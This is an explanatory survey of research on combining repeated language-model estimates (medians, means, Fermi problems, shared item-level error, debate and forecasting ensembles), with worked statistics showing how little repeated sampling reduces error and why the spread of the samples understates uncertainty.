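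The activations had to contain this information in some form, since they determine the probabilities of every digit that follows. The new finding is how easily a small network can extract it. This also means that the spread of Llama-2's answers is largely set once the model has processed the series, and doesn't just build up from chance choices as it writes.

The coverage figures, however, measure how well the probe reproduces Llama-2's draws, not how well it predicts true outcomes. Where the draws miss the true value, a probe that reproduces them perfectly will miss it too. Training the probe to predict true outcomes would mean using the same pinball loss on the values that actually followed each series.

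## Guesstimation: the median of thirty guesses at a quantity

The number of marbles that fill a measuring cup is fixed, so if a model gives thirty different answers, they are all sampled estimates.

The idea of taking the median of such guesses comes from the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses is usually closer to the truth than a typical guess. But asking a model thirty times is more like asking one person thirty times than asking thirty people, and psychologists have also studied repeated guesses from one person.

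### One person guessing twice

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. The first guesses were off by about 131 years. Half of the students then guessed again. The other half had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again from that new perspective. Herzog and Hertwig averaged each student's two guesses and, for comparison, also averaged first guesses from different students.

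| Source of the second guess | Pairs with the truth between the two guesses | Reduction in error from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 7.9% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Same person, told to assume the first guess was wrong | 13.6% | 4.1 percentage points |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1 percentage points |

The middle column explains the last one. Suppose the true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 are off by 15 on average, and their midpoint, 115, is also off by 15. Guesses of 110 and 80 are off by 15 on average too, but their midpoint, 95, is off by only 5. Averaging helps only when guesses fall on both sides of the true value, and one person's guesses seldom do. Herzog and Hertwig assume that someone who answers the same question twice uses much the same knowledge both times, so that only the random part of the error changes. They cite a 2008 experiment by Vul and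 Pashler in which averaging one person's guesses helped more when more time passed between them.

The benefit of reconsidering is disputed. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for those who reconsidered. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median improvement over the 40 questions, and a repeated answer counts as no improvement, so more than half of the students who simply guessed again scored zero. When White and Antonakis compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, both groups had improved by 5.1 years. *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig's 2013 reply, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but argued that people's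 reluctance to change an answer is a real effect and belongs in the analysis. Both teams agree that averaging one person's guesses helps.

When a model makes each guess in a new conversation, its earlier guesses can't influence later ones, but they all rely on the same knowledge. Asking for several guesses in one reply isn't clearly better. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked recent models for five weighted estimates at once, mostly of probabilities, and found no consistent gain in accuracy.

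### Marbles, car sales and votes

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested the median of thirty guesses on three sets of questions. In the first, the model estimates how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters fill each of five containers, such as a shot glass or an Altoids tin. The researchers found the answers by filling the containers. In the second, the model estimates 15 quantities, nearly all from 2024, given an earlier figure for each. For example, it estimates Ford's sales for the second quarter of 2024, given those for the same quarter of 2023. In the third, it estimates Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and in Washington, D.C., given the results since 1976.

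Ten models answered, all of them now old. Each reasoned step by step and gave 30 answers per question at a temperature of 1. The researchers compared the median of the 30 with their mean, with the most common answer, and with a single answer at temperature 0. The error is the distance from the true value divided by the true value, so a guess of 93 marbles for a cup that holds 62 scores 0.5. These are the average errors on the container questions:

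| Model | Median | Most common answer | Mean | Single answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 1,593 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.57 | 28.1 | 80.4 | 12.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.33 | 33.7 | 55.7 | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.25 | 88.4 | 3,705 | 36.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.55 | 2.17 | 239 | 1.31 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 4.80 | 2.80 |
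| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| University students | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median has the lowest error in every row, often by a huge margin. But this error measure has no upper limit for guesses that are too high, while a guess of zero scores only 1. Someone who answered "zero" to all 15 questions would therefore have tied with GPT-4's median and beaten four of the other models. The median guess of about 65 students per question beat most of the models, but not the best three.

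GPT-4 also gained almost nothing from the extra 29 answers, and the same is true on the other two sets:

| Model | 2024 quantities: median | 2024 quantities: single answer | Harris's vote: median | Harris's vote: single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 1.79 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | – | – | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.45 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
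| Llama 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 8.54 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Taking the median helped most with models whose single answer was sometimes absurd. Every question about the 2024 quantities includes an earlier figure, and repeating that figure would have scored 0.085. The medians from seven of the nine models scored between 0.08 and 0.10, so taking the median removed bad answers but did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

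The election guesses show an error that the median cannot remove. Chuang and colleagues converted Llama 2 7B's medians into electoral votes, which gave Donald Trump 194. He won 312. The other three methods gave him between 148 and 191, so the median was the closest, but all four predicted the wrong winner.

The median did worse in a further test on the 2025 German election. Eight models predicted the Social Democrats' vote share in each of the 16 states, and the median beat the single answer for only four of the models. Most of the medians were off by 55% to 70%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the models know less about Germany than about the United States. A simpler explanation is that the party's national share fell from 25.7% to 16.4%, so any forecast close to the previous result would have been far too high, and repeating it would not have helped. GPT-4's most common answer had an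 error of exactly 1.00, the score for predicting 0% in every state, which suggests that the researchers counted refusals as zeros.

### The most common answer and the mean

Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, is a standard way to combine draws on maths and multiple-choice questions. It suits these questions because an answer is either right or wrong. If the right option is C, B is no better than D, so the best choice is the option most likely to be exactly right.

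A vote ignores how close two numerical answers are, so it treats 81 and 82 marbles as being just as different as 81 and 73,384. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses how many stars a reviewer gave a keyboard, assigning a probability of 30% to one star, 30% to three and 40% to five. If those probabilities were right, the most common answer, five, would be off by 1.8 stars on average, while the median, three, would be off by 1.4.

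In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers to the question about marbles in a cup, from 0 to 73,384. No answer appeared more than once, so a vote could only be settled by picking one at random. The median was 81, and the true value was 62. The mean must have been above 2,400, because the largest answer alone contributes that much.

The other example is Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, which was $21.3 billion. In 9 of its 30 draws, Mistral 7B output 0 on the grounds that the question was unanswerable, and this became the most common answer. Other draws, based on rapid growth, reached $65 billion. The median was near $25.7 billion. Without the nine zeros it would have been the same or higher, so the refusals, if anything, happened to move the median closer to the true figure.

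Choosing the most common answer also takes far more samples than taking the median. On the 2024 quantities and the election, the median of 5 answers was more accurate than the most common of 30.

The median's advantage over the mean is less general. On vote shares, which leave less room for extreme answers, the two tied for five models, the mean was better for three, and the median was better for two. One of those two was Llama 2 7B, whose mean gave Harris more than 100% of the vote in several states. This pattern suggests that the median does better mainly because it ignores outliers. Chuang and colleagues consider the reason unclear, because neither the skewness nor the standard deviation of the answers predicted the size of the gain. But they measured that gain against the most common answer, so their analysis does little to explain why the median beats the mean.

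If outliers explain most of the median's benefit, better models should benefit less. Lukasik and colleagues saw this when they took the median of 16 draws from Google's PaLM 2 to predict star ratings. Using the median instead of a single answer reduced the average error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest version but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest.

### Thirty answers from GPT-5, Gemini and Claude

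Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, ran a similar test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much stronger than the models above. They first tried historical dates and celebrities' ages, but the models recalled the answers or looked them up, so the final test used eight harder questions. Five are Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the cost of rebuilding New York's subway. The other three give past share prices for Google and Amazon and past subscriber numbers for Disney+, without naming the company, and ask for the 2024 value.

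Each model answered every question 30 times, giving a best estimate and a 90% interval but no written reasoning. A fourth set pooled ten answers from each model, bringing the total to 960.

Brenne and Meske averaged the answers and report that this reduced the error almost everywhere. Averaging could not have increased the error because, as with the students' pairs of guesses, the mean is never further off than the individual answers are on average. Only the size of the reduction is informative, and it was modest, at most 11 percentage points for GPT-5, 18 for Gemini and 10 for Claude. On five of the eight questions, averaging removed less than 3% of Claude's error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found a similarly small gain of about 6% on Fermi problems with smaller open models. They attribute its small size to errors that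 all of a model's answers share.

The median has no such guarantee. If the truth is 100 and the draws are 60, 60 and 90, the median is off by 40, while the draws are off by 30 on average. Brenne and Meske list the medians without grading them, but their figures show that the median was closer to the truth than the mean in about ten of the 24 combinations of model and question, and worse than a typical single answer in eight. Its clearest success was on the subway question, where Gemini's answers included some enormous figures and their mean was off by 403%, compared with 133% for the median.

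Pooling the models' answers helped most on that same question, because Claude's estimates were mostly too low and the other two models' too high. The mean of the pooled answers was off by 72%, compared with 110% for a typical single answer. In a newer experiment with photographs of plastic disks in a jar, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) also found that averaging one guess from each of three small models lowered the squared error on a logarithmic scale, from 0.230 to 0.195.

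### Whether scattered guesses were worse guesses

Using the spread as a measure of uncertainty assumes that errors are larger on questions where the guesses are more scattered. Chuang and colleagues do not report whether they were. Their marble example shows that the standard deviation can be misleading, since the guesses had a standard deviation of 17,654 but their median was only 19 marbles too high.

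Brenne and Meske do not report the relationship either, but their medians and standard deviations allow a rough check. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation as a percentage of the median, and the error is the median's distance from the correct answer as a percentage of that answer.

| Question | GPT-5: spread / error | Gemini: spread / error | Claude: spread / error |
|---|---|---|---|
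| Average income worldwide | 13 / 23 | 27 / 24 | 15 / 5 |
| Cost of rebuilding the subway | 91 / 100 | 456 / 133 | 33 / 38 |
| Restaurant spending per person | 14 / 16 | 29 / 1 | 36 / 25 |
| Petrol used over a car's lifetime | 43 / 30 | 41 / 4 | 37 / 95 |
| Blood donations per day | 24 / 15 | 26 / 2 | 27 / 84 |
| Google share price | 18 / 22 | 27 / 25 | 9 / 17 |
| Amazon share price | 16 / 18 | 16 / 29 | 5 / 21 |
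| Disney+ subscribers | 1 / 0.4 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 |

The spread is somewhat informative about the error. Ranking the eight questions by spread and by error gives a correlation of about 0.8 for Claude, 0.6 for GPT-5 and 0.2 to 0.4 for Gemini, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only eight questions, even 0.6 could easily arise by chance, and much of the agreement comes from the questions about the subway and Disney+. The correct answers to the Fermi problems are also uncertain, because they come from a public collection that, according to Fortuna and Bertalanič, contains some implausible values.

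The spread is a much less reliable measure of the error's size. Gemini's answers on petrol were widely scattered, but their median was almost right. Its answers on Amazon were its second most consistent, but the error of their median was its second largest.

The models' own 90% intervals were too narrow. On average, GPT-5's contained the correct answer 74% of the time, Claude's 66% and Gemini's 54%. Wider intervals tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.51 and 0.28 respectively. Brenne and Meske take this as a sign that the models can assess their own uncertainty, but acknowledge that the correlation may only reflect differences between hard and easy questions. The correlation doesn't show that, among 30 answers to the same question, those with wider intervals are less accurate.

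Averaging the 30 lower bounds and the 30 upper bounds gives one interval per question. This interval contained the correct answer on six of the eight questions for GPT-5 and Claude, five for Gemini and all eight for the pooled answers.

Claude's forecasts for Amazon show how a stated interval can include uncertainty that the spread leaves out. The 30 estimates had a median of $145 and a standard deviation of $6.61, but the actual average price was $184.63, six standard deviations above the median. The mean of the estimates had exactly the same error as a typical single estimate, so all 30 must have been too low. Any range taken from those estimates would have missed the actual price, but 57% of the intervals that Claude gave alongside them contained it.

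## 2.51 million Fermi estimates: the error that repeated samples share

Claude's estimates of Amazon's share price were all too low, but eight questions are too few to show how common such shared errors are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 11 had fewer than 15 billion.

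The main questions were 529 Fermi problems from the public collection that Brenne and Meske also used. Half of the correct answers lie between about 60 and 40,000,000, but they range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. Each model answered each question about 350 times at a temperature of 0.4, in groups of 2 to 30 draws. All the draws in a group used the same prompt, and none had access to another's answer.

With quantities this varied, the natural unit of error is a power of ten:

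error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and an estimate a hundred times too low has an error of −2. Unlike percentage error, this measure gives errors of equal size to guesses that are too high or too low by the same factor. Depending on the model, a single answer fell within half a power of ten of the truth, or a factor of about three, on only 12% to 34% of the questions, and was off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%.

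### An error in three parts

Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of draw k on question j into three parts:

error(j, k) = μ + c(j) + u(j, k)

The overall bias, μ, is the model's average error across all questions. The item-level error, c(j), is the model's average error on question j minus μ, and every draw on that question shares it. The residual, u(j, k), is the remaining error, which differs from draw to draw.

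One question asks how far the people of Australia would reach if they joined hands in a line. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. In a companion paper, Fortuna and Bertalanič list five answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model: 2.5, 2.5, 3, 4 and 25 million. The errors, in log10 units, are −1.26, −1.26, −1.18, −1.06 and −0.26, with a mean of about −1. Subtracting that mean leaves residuals of −0.26, −0.26, −0.18, −0.05 and +0.74.

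The median answer is 3 million, with an error of −1.18, which is the shared error of −1 plus the median residual of −0.18. The errors add this way in any sample, because adding a constant to every draw shifts their median and mean by that constant. Combining draws can cancel residuals, but it leaves μ and c(j) unchanged.

For the mean of N draws, the expected squared error can be worked out exactly. Let A be the variance of the item-level errors between questions, and B the average variance of the residuals within a question. The combined error is μ + c(j) plus the mean of N residuals. When this is squared and averaged over the questions, the cross terms vanish, because the item-level errors average zero over the questions and the residuals average zero within each one. The mean of N independent residuals has a variance of B/N, so

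expected squared error = μ² + A + B/N

More draws shrink only the last term. (The "mean" here is the mean of the logarithms, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the estimates. With a median the last term is different, but the first two are the same.)

The share of the variance that lies between questions is

ρ = A/(A + B)

This is also the correlation between the errors of two draws across the questions, since c(j) is what the two draws have in common. It leads to the effective number of draws. Imagine n draws that share no error but are each as inaccurate as a real draw, with variance A + B. Their mean has a variance of (A + B)/n. Setting this equal to A + B/N and solving for n gives

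effective number of draws = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The median ρ across the 15 models was 0.906. At that value, two draws are equivalent to 1.05 independent draws, ten to 1.09 and thirty to 1.10. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 1.104, however large the sample.

A high ρ reflects errors that the draws share because they come from the same model, not any influence of one draw on another. On any one question, the residuals of two draws in the same group were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and +0.03.

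### What thirty draws gained

In practice, averaging thirty draws reduced the error of a single answer by 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% at most. The median of thirty draws did slightly worse, with a reduction of 1.0%. For the largest Llama model, thirty draws were no more accurate than one. (These figures are for absolute error. Fortuna and Bertalanič counted any error above five powers of ten as five, so that a few absurd answers would not dominate.)

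They also calculated how much averaging thirty draws would have helped if the errors had fallen evenly on both sides of the truth. They kept the size of each draw's error but gave it a random sign, which removes everything that the draws on a question share. Averaging would then have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

They repeated the test on 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and on the 15 container questions from the guesstimation study.

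| Questions | ρ | Thirty draws count as | Error reduction, median model | Largest reduction | Reduction with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 Fermi problems | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.7% | 5.4% | 74–79% |
| 500 Science Olympiad questions | 0.887 | 1.12 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 57–76% |
| 15 container questions | 0.763 | 1.30 | 2.1% | 21.7% | 81–85% |

The 21.7% figure is for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its ρ on the container questions was only 0.19, so thirty draws were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones. The formula predicts a gain in this case because most of the error varies from draw to draw. The result also fits the large gains that Chuang and colleagues found for weak models with widely scattered answers.

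The gain of 1.7% is smaller than we would expect from ρ alone. Leaving overall bias aside, unlimited draws with ρ at 0.906 could remove up to 9.4% of the squared error, which would reduce the error's typical size by about 5%. But absolute error falls only when some draws are too high and others too low, as the experiment with students' guesses showed.

The companion paper, which used ten models and somewhat different scoring, found that the shared part made up 87% of the squared error. Values are similar when models give verdicts instead of estimates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to models that rated each item ten times. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

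ρ falls whenever the draws become noisier, even if the shared error stays the same, so a low ρ is not a sign of quality. When Fortuna and Bertalanič added random noise to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, ρ dropped by 0.62 and the error of a group of five rose by half an order of magnitude.

### Estimates pulled towards a million

Some of the shared error depends on the size of the quantity being estimated. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at about two million for the median model. All 15 models were too high on average for quantities below one million and too low on average for those above one billion.

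The slope of a line fitted to each model's errors against the logarithm of the true answer measures the strength of this compression. The slopes ran from −0.21 to −0.48. For Qwen2.5-72B, which had the median slope of −0.37, the line predicts no error when the true answer is about 400,000. It predicts that a typical estimate will be about nine times too high when the true answer is one thousand, and about eighteen times too low when it is one billion.

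Users cannot correct compression by stretching the estimates back out. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight-line correction on questions with known answers, the fitted line pulled the estimates even closer together. The correction removed some overall bias but left the item-level error as it was. Someone who knows little about a quantity does well to guess near the middle of the usual range, and will then be too high on small quantities and too low on large ones. A user who sees an estimate of 100,000 can't tell from it whether the true value is lower or higher.

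The straight-line trend accounts for a median of only 17% of A, so most of the item-level error is specific to the question.

Researchers have also found a kind of compression inside the models. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) both report that language models represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, on which the step from 10 to 100 is about as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič describe their result as a behavioural counterpart to this compression. The connection seems very loose, because they already measure errors on a logarithmic scale, and such a scale does not itself pull estimates towards its middle.

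### Changing the spread without changing the error

Raising the temperature makes the draws differ more. If the spread measured what a model doesn't know, a wider spread should come with a larger error, or at least with errors that cancel better when the draws are combined. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this by running four models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, with ten draws per question. The table shows the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile of the draws on the median question. It also shows the error of the ten draws combined, in powers of ten.

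| Model | Middle half at 0.4 | Middle half at 1.0 | Error at 0.4 | Error at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no width | factor of 2.4 | 2.128 | 2.126 |
| Qwen3-8B | no width | factor of 2.3 | 2.083 | 2.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | no width | factor of 3.0 | 2.021 | 2.008 |
| gpt-oss-20b | factor of 2.5 | factor of 3.5 | 1.617 | 1.646 |

At the lower temperature, a user of Qwen3-14B would typically see at least half of the draws agree and might take this as a sign of low uncertainty. At the higher temperature, the estimates would differ by a factor of three. The error was about two orders of magnitude at both temperatures. For the four models combined, temperature changed the error of the group by about 1% at most.

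*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives part of the reason. It proves that applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole answers doesn't change which answers are possible or how they rank by probability. If 3 million is the most likely answer at a low temperature, it is still the most likely at a high one. In practice the decoder applies temperature to each token separately, so the result holds only approximately.

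By contrast, debate narrowed the spread. Five copies of a model each gave an estimate, then had two rounds in which they read one another's answers and could revise their own. The middle half of the five estimates typically spanned a factor of about 1.6 before the revisions and 1.03 after them, a fall of 93% on the logarithmic scale. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same number on half or more of the questions.

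The standard deviation of the item-level error, the square root of A, was 2.64 powers of ten both before and after the debate. The average error was 2.281 for a single answer, 2.251 for five combined answers, and 2.233 for five answers after debate. Combining answers and debate together reduced the error by 2.1% and took fifteen times the computation. Debate improved the results of eight models and worsened those of four.

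On the Australian question, agreement grew while accuracy fell. Only the draw of 25 million metres was near the truth. After the model was given the other four draws, it divided its own correct calculation by ten, and its stated reason was that most of the others were around 4 million.

In a further set of runs, each copy revised its answer twice without seeing the others' answers. This reduced the error at least as much as debate did (by 0.029 compared with 0.021), so the small benefit of debate probably comes from the chance to revise. The spread started at 0.22 powers of ten, then fell to 0.05 when the copies read each other's answers and rose to 0.43 when they did not. The same model could therefore give a narrow, medium or wide spread on the same questions with almost the same accuracy.

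(A fault in the software showed some copies a misread number in 22.5% of these groups. Leaving those groups out did not change the results for copies of a single model.)

Changing the prompt or the model did reduce the error. Six of the models answered under two prompts, one that only asked for an estimate and one that told the model to break the quantity into factors and multiply them. The second prompt lowered the average error by 0.20 powers of ten, while going from one draw to thirty lowered it by about 0.035 for the median model. Anyone planning thirty draws would have done better to use some of them to try a different prompt.

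Giving each of five models a different estimation method, such as comparing with a known quantity or finding upper and lower bounds, lowered the error by 4.6%, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Having a calculator multiply the factors made the estimates much worse, apparently because the models had chosen the wrong factors. Combining answers from different models helped more than sampling one model repeatedly, but no mixture clearly beat the most accurate model on its own.

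### What a shared error does to an interval

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model has no overall bias, its errors follow a bell curve with a total variance of 1, and the spread is the same on every question. If ρ is 0.906, A is 0.906 and B is 0.094. A user takes thirty draws and wants a 95% interval.

The standard deviation of the draws is √0.094, or 0.31. A user who takes this as the uncertainty will report a 95% interval of the combined estimate plus or minus 0.60 (1.96 × 0.31). But the error of the combined estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.906 + 0.094/30), or 0.95. The interval therefore extends only 0.63 of that standard deviation to either side and contains the true value about 47% of the time.

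If the unit is a power of ten, the reported interval runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, but an interval that covered 95% of the true values would run from 1/74 of the estimate to 74 times it.

Taking more draws does not fix this. It also worsens another mistake, building the interval from the sampling error of the mean (0.31 divided by the square root of the number of draws). That interval would contain the true value about 9% of the time with 30 draws and less than 2% of the time with 900.

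Under the same assumptions, the coverage for other values of ρ is as follows.

| ρ | Where Fortuna and Bertalanič found this value | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval from the spread of thirty draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | gpt-oss-20b, container questions | over 99% |
| 0.50 | – | 95% |
| 0.76 | median model, container questions | 72% |
| 0.84 | gpt-oss-20b, Fermi problems | 61% |
| 0.91 | median model, Fermi problems | 47% |
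| 0.99 | Llama 3.3 70B, Fermi problems | 18% |

The spread gives about the right coverage when A and B are equal. The intervals are too wide when A is smaller than B and too narrow when A is larger. The user can't tell from the sample which case applies, because estimating A requires questions with known answers.

Real intervals could easily do worse than the table suggests. For five of the 15 models, the middle half of a group of five draws had almost no width on at least half of the questions, so an interval between the quartiles would be practically a single number.

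The assumption of equal spread also ignores a possible advantage of the method. If the draws scatter more on questions where the model's error is larger, the spread can still help a user identify doubtful estimates, even though it is far too small as a measure of the error. There was some sign of this in Brenne and Meske's eight questions. An average such as ρ can't show whether this happens, because ρ can be the same whether or not the spread tracks the error from question to question.

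### How far the figure of 0.906 can be trusted

The biggest limitation is that the models had to answer before reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič disabled the models' thinking modes, and the prompts asked for the final number before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect it. On the Australian question, in four of the five draws, the final number was about ten times smaller than the product in the explanation that followed. A model that did the multiplication first might not have made this shared error.

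According to the companion paper, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, regardless of the prompt. On the Fermi problems, it had the lowest error of the 15 models, a lower ρ than most and the largest gain from thirty draws. Its reasoning may explain these results, but it may also differ from the other models in many other ways.

The answer key also contains errors. It gives the number of a person's ancestors as 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A wrong reference value shifts the error of every draw by the same amount, so it counts as item-level error even if the model was right. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key, and found 29 of the 529. Dropping these lowered the median error only from 1.86 to 1.78. The companion paper's much broader filter removed 144 questions and lowered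 the shared part from 87% to 82% of the squared error. Wrong reference values therefore inflate the result somewhat but do not explain it.

The errors are also heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The median error was 1.86 powers of ten, the mean 3.65 and the largest 142. The variance therefore depends on how researchers treat the extremes. In the companion paper, the shared part ranged from 86% to 94% as the limit on errors went from two powers of ten to no limit, so the main finding holds. The 47% figure, however, assumes a bell curve only for convenience.

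Finally, ρ depends on the set of questions as well as the model. If removing the hardest questions halved A without changing how much the draws vary, ρ in the illustration would fall from 0.906 to 0.83, even though the model was the same. A user who wants to know ρ for sales forecasts therefore has to measure it on past sales forecasts rather than use the value for Fermi problems.

### What could change with frontier models

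The algebra applies to any model, however capable. The size of A relative to B could differ between models, which would change the 1.10 effective draws, the 1.7% gain and the 47% coverage.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models have a lower ρ on Fermi problems. On the five that Brenne and Meske used, the medians from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all within a factor of 2.4 of the reference answer, far closer than most of the answers from the 15 open models. If their draws follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the published medians and standard deviations imply that the shared error made up about 30% of the squared error for Gemini, 45% for GPT-5 and 70% for Claude. These rough figures come from only five questions and depend heavily on the subway question, but they suggest that a ρ of 0.906 may be much too high for such models.

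Results from a law school admission test also show errors that repeated samples do not share. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on one set of 1,037 questions, taking the most common of five answers raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%. That corrected 18 of about 28 errors, so most of the errors in GPT-5's single answers were not shared. Claude Opus 4 gained less, with 13 wrong answers corrected and 4 right answers made wrong. The paper nevertheless describes the errors of frontier models as deterministic, because the models typically chose the same wrong answer in all five draws.

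Thinking before answering may reduce a model's errors but make the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched thinking on and off in two sizes of Qwen3, keeping each model otherwise the same. Across five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions, thinking reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the draws were right from 37% to 14%. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. With the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

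If estimates of quantities behave in the same way, a thinking model will be wrong less often, but its draws will agree more closely when it is wrong. Its average error would fall, but the spread would be a less reliable sign of the errors that remained. Fortuna and Bertalanič's companion paper offers some evidence against this. On maths, science and general knowledge questions, the two models that reasoned before answering had a lower correlation between draws than the others (0.66 compared with 0.81). However, that correlation measures whether draws are right or wrong together, not whether the wrong draws give the same answer.

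For reasoning models, the spread may not be the best available measure of uncertainty. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared agreement between draws with the confidence stated in the models' responses. Agreement consistently predicted whether an answer was right less well than stated confidence did, and combining the two measures with two draws worked better than using either alone with many more draws.

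## AIA Forecaster: ten runs for the probability of an event

Whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month depends on events that haven't happened yet, and the evidence changes every week, so systems that forecast such events usually search the news before they answer. Two runs of the same model may read different articles, so their errors may be less alike than those of repeated Fermi estimates.

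*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, ten times on the same yes-or-no question. In each run, the model chooses its own search queries, uses the results to decide what to look up next, and ends with a probability and its reasons. No run has access to another's work. A supervisor model then looks for points where the runs disagree and searches for evidence that could settle them. Finally, a formula moves the combined probability away from 50%.

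The runs differ because tokens are sampled randomly, and because one run may miss an important article and another may start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events happened in the past).

Most of the tests used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public collection that includes forecasts from the general public and from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. For a harder test, the researchers collected 322 questions on politics, economics and technology from a prediction market, where people bet on events. They posed each question as of five dates, making 1,610 questions in all.

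### What the spread of ten probabilities leaves out

The ten reports are sampled estimates of the event's probability. For a yes-or-no event, a combined forecast of p implies a variance of p(1 − p) for the outcome, however much the reports differ.

If all ten runs report 70%, the variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, all of it from uncertainty within the reports. If five runs report 60% and five report 80%, and the two figures are equally likely to be right, the combined forecast is still 70% and the variance is still 0.21. Disagreement between the runs now accounts for 0.01 of that variance, and uncertainty within the reports accounts for the other 0.20.

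A range of 60% to 80% therefore describes what another run might produce, and isn't extra uncertainty to add to the forecast. Someone deciding whether to take a bet would act on the 70% whether the range was wide or narrow. A user might still move the forecast towards 50% when the runs differ widely, but would need evidence that forecasts tend to be overconfident in such cases.

### Mean and median

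On the 498 questions, all three simple ways of combining ten runs had a lower, and so better, Brier score than a single run.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random for each question | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |

The mean had to beat the average run. Let m be the mean of the reports p(i), and y the outcome. Each run's error splits into two parts:

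p(i) − y = (p(i) − m) + (m − y)

Squaring this and averaging over the runs gives three terms. The cross term contains the average of p(i) − m, which is zero because m is the mean. What remains is

average of (p(i) − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (p(i) − m)²

So the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the runs minus their variance. Alur and colleagues make the weaker point that the mean must do better than the runs do on average whenever their forecasts differ. The identity also shows that this gain equals the variance.

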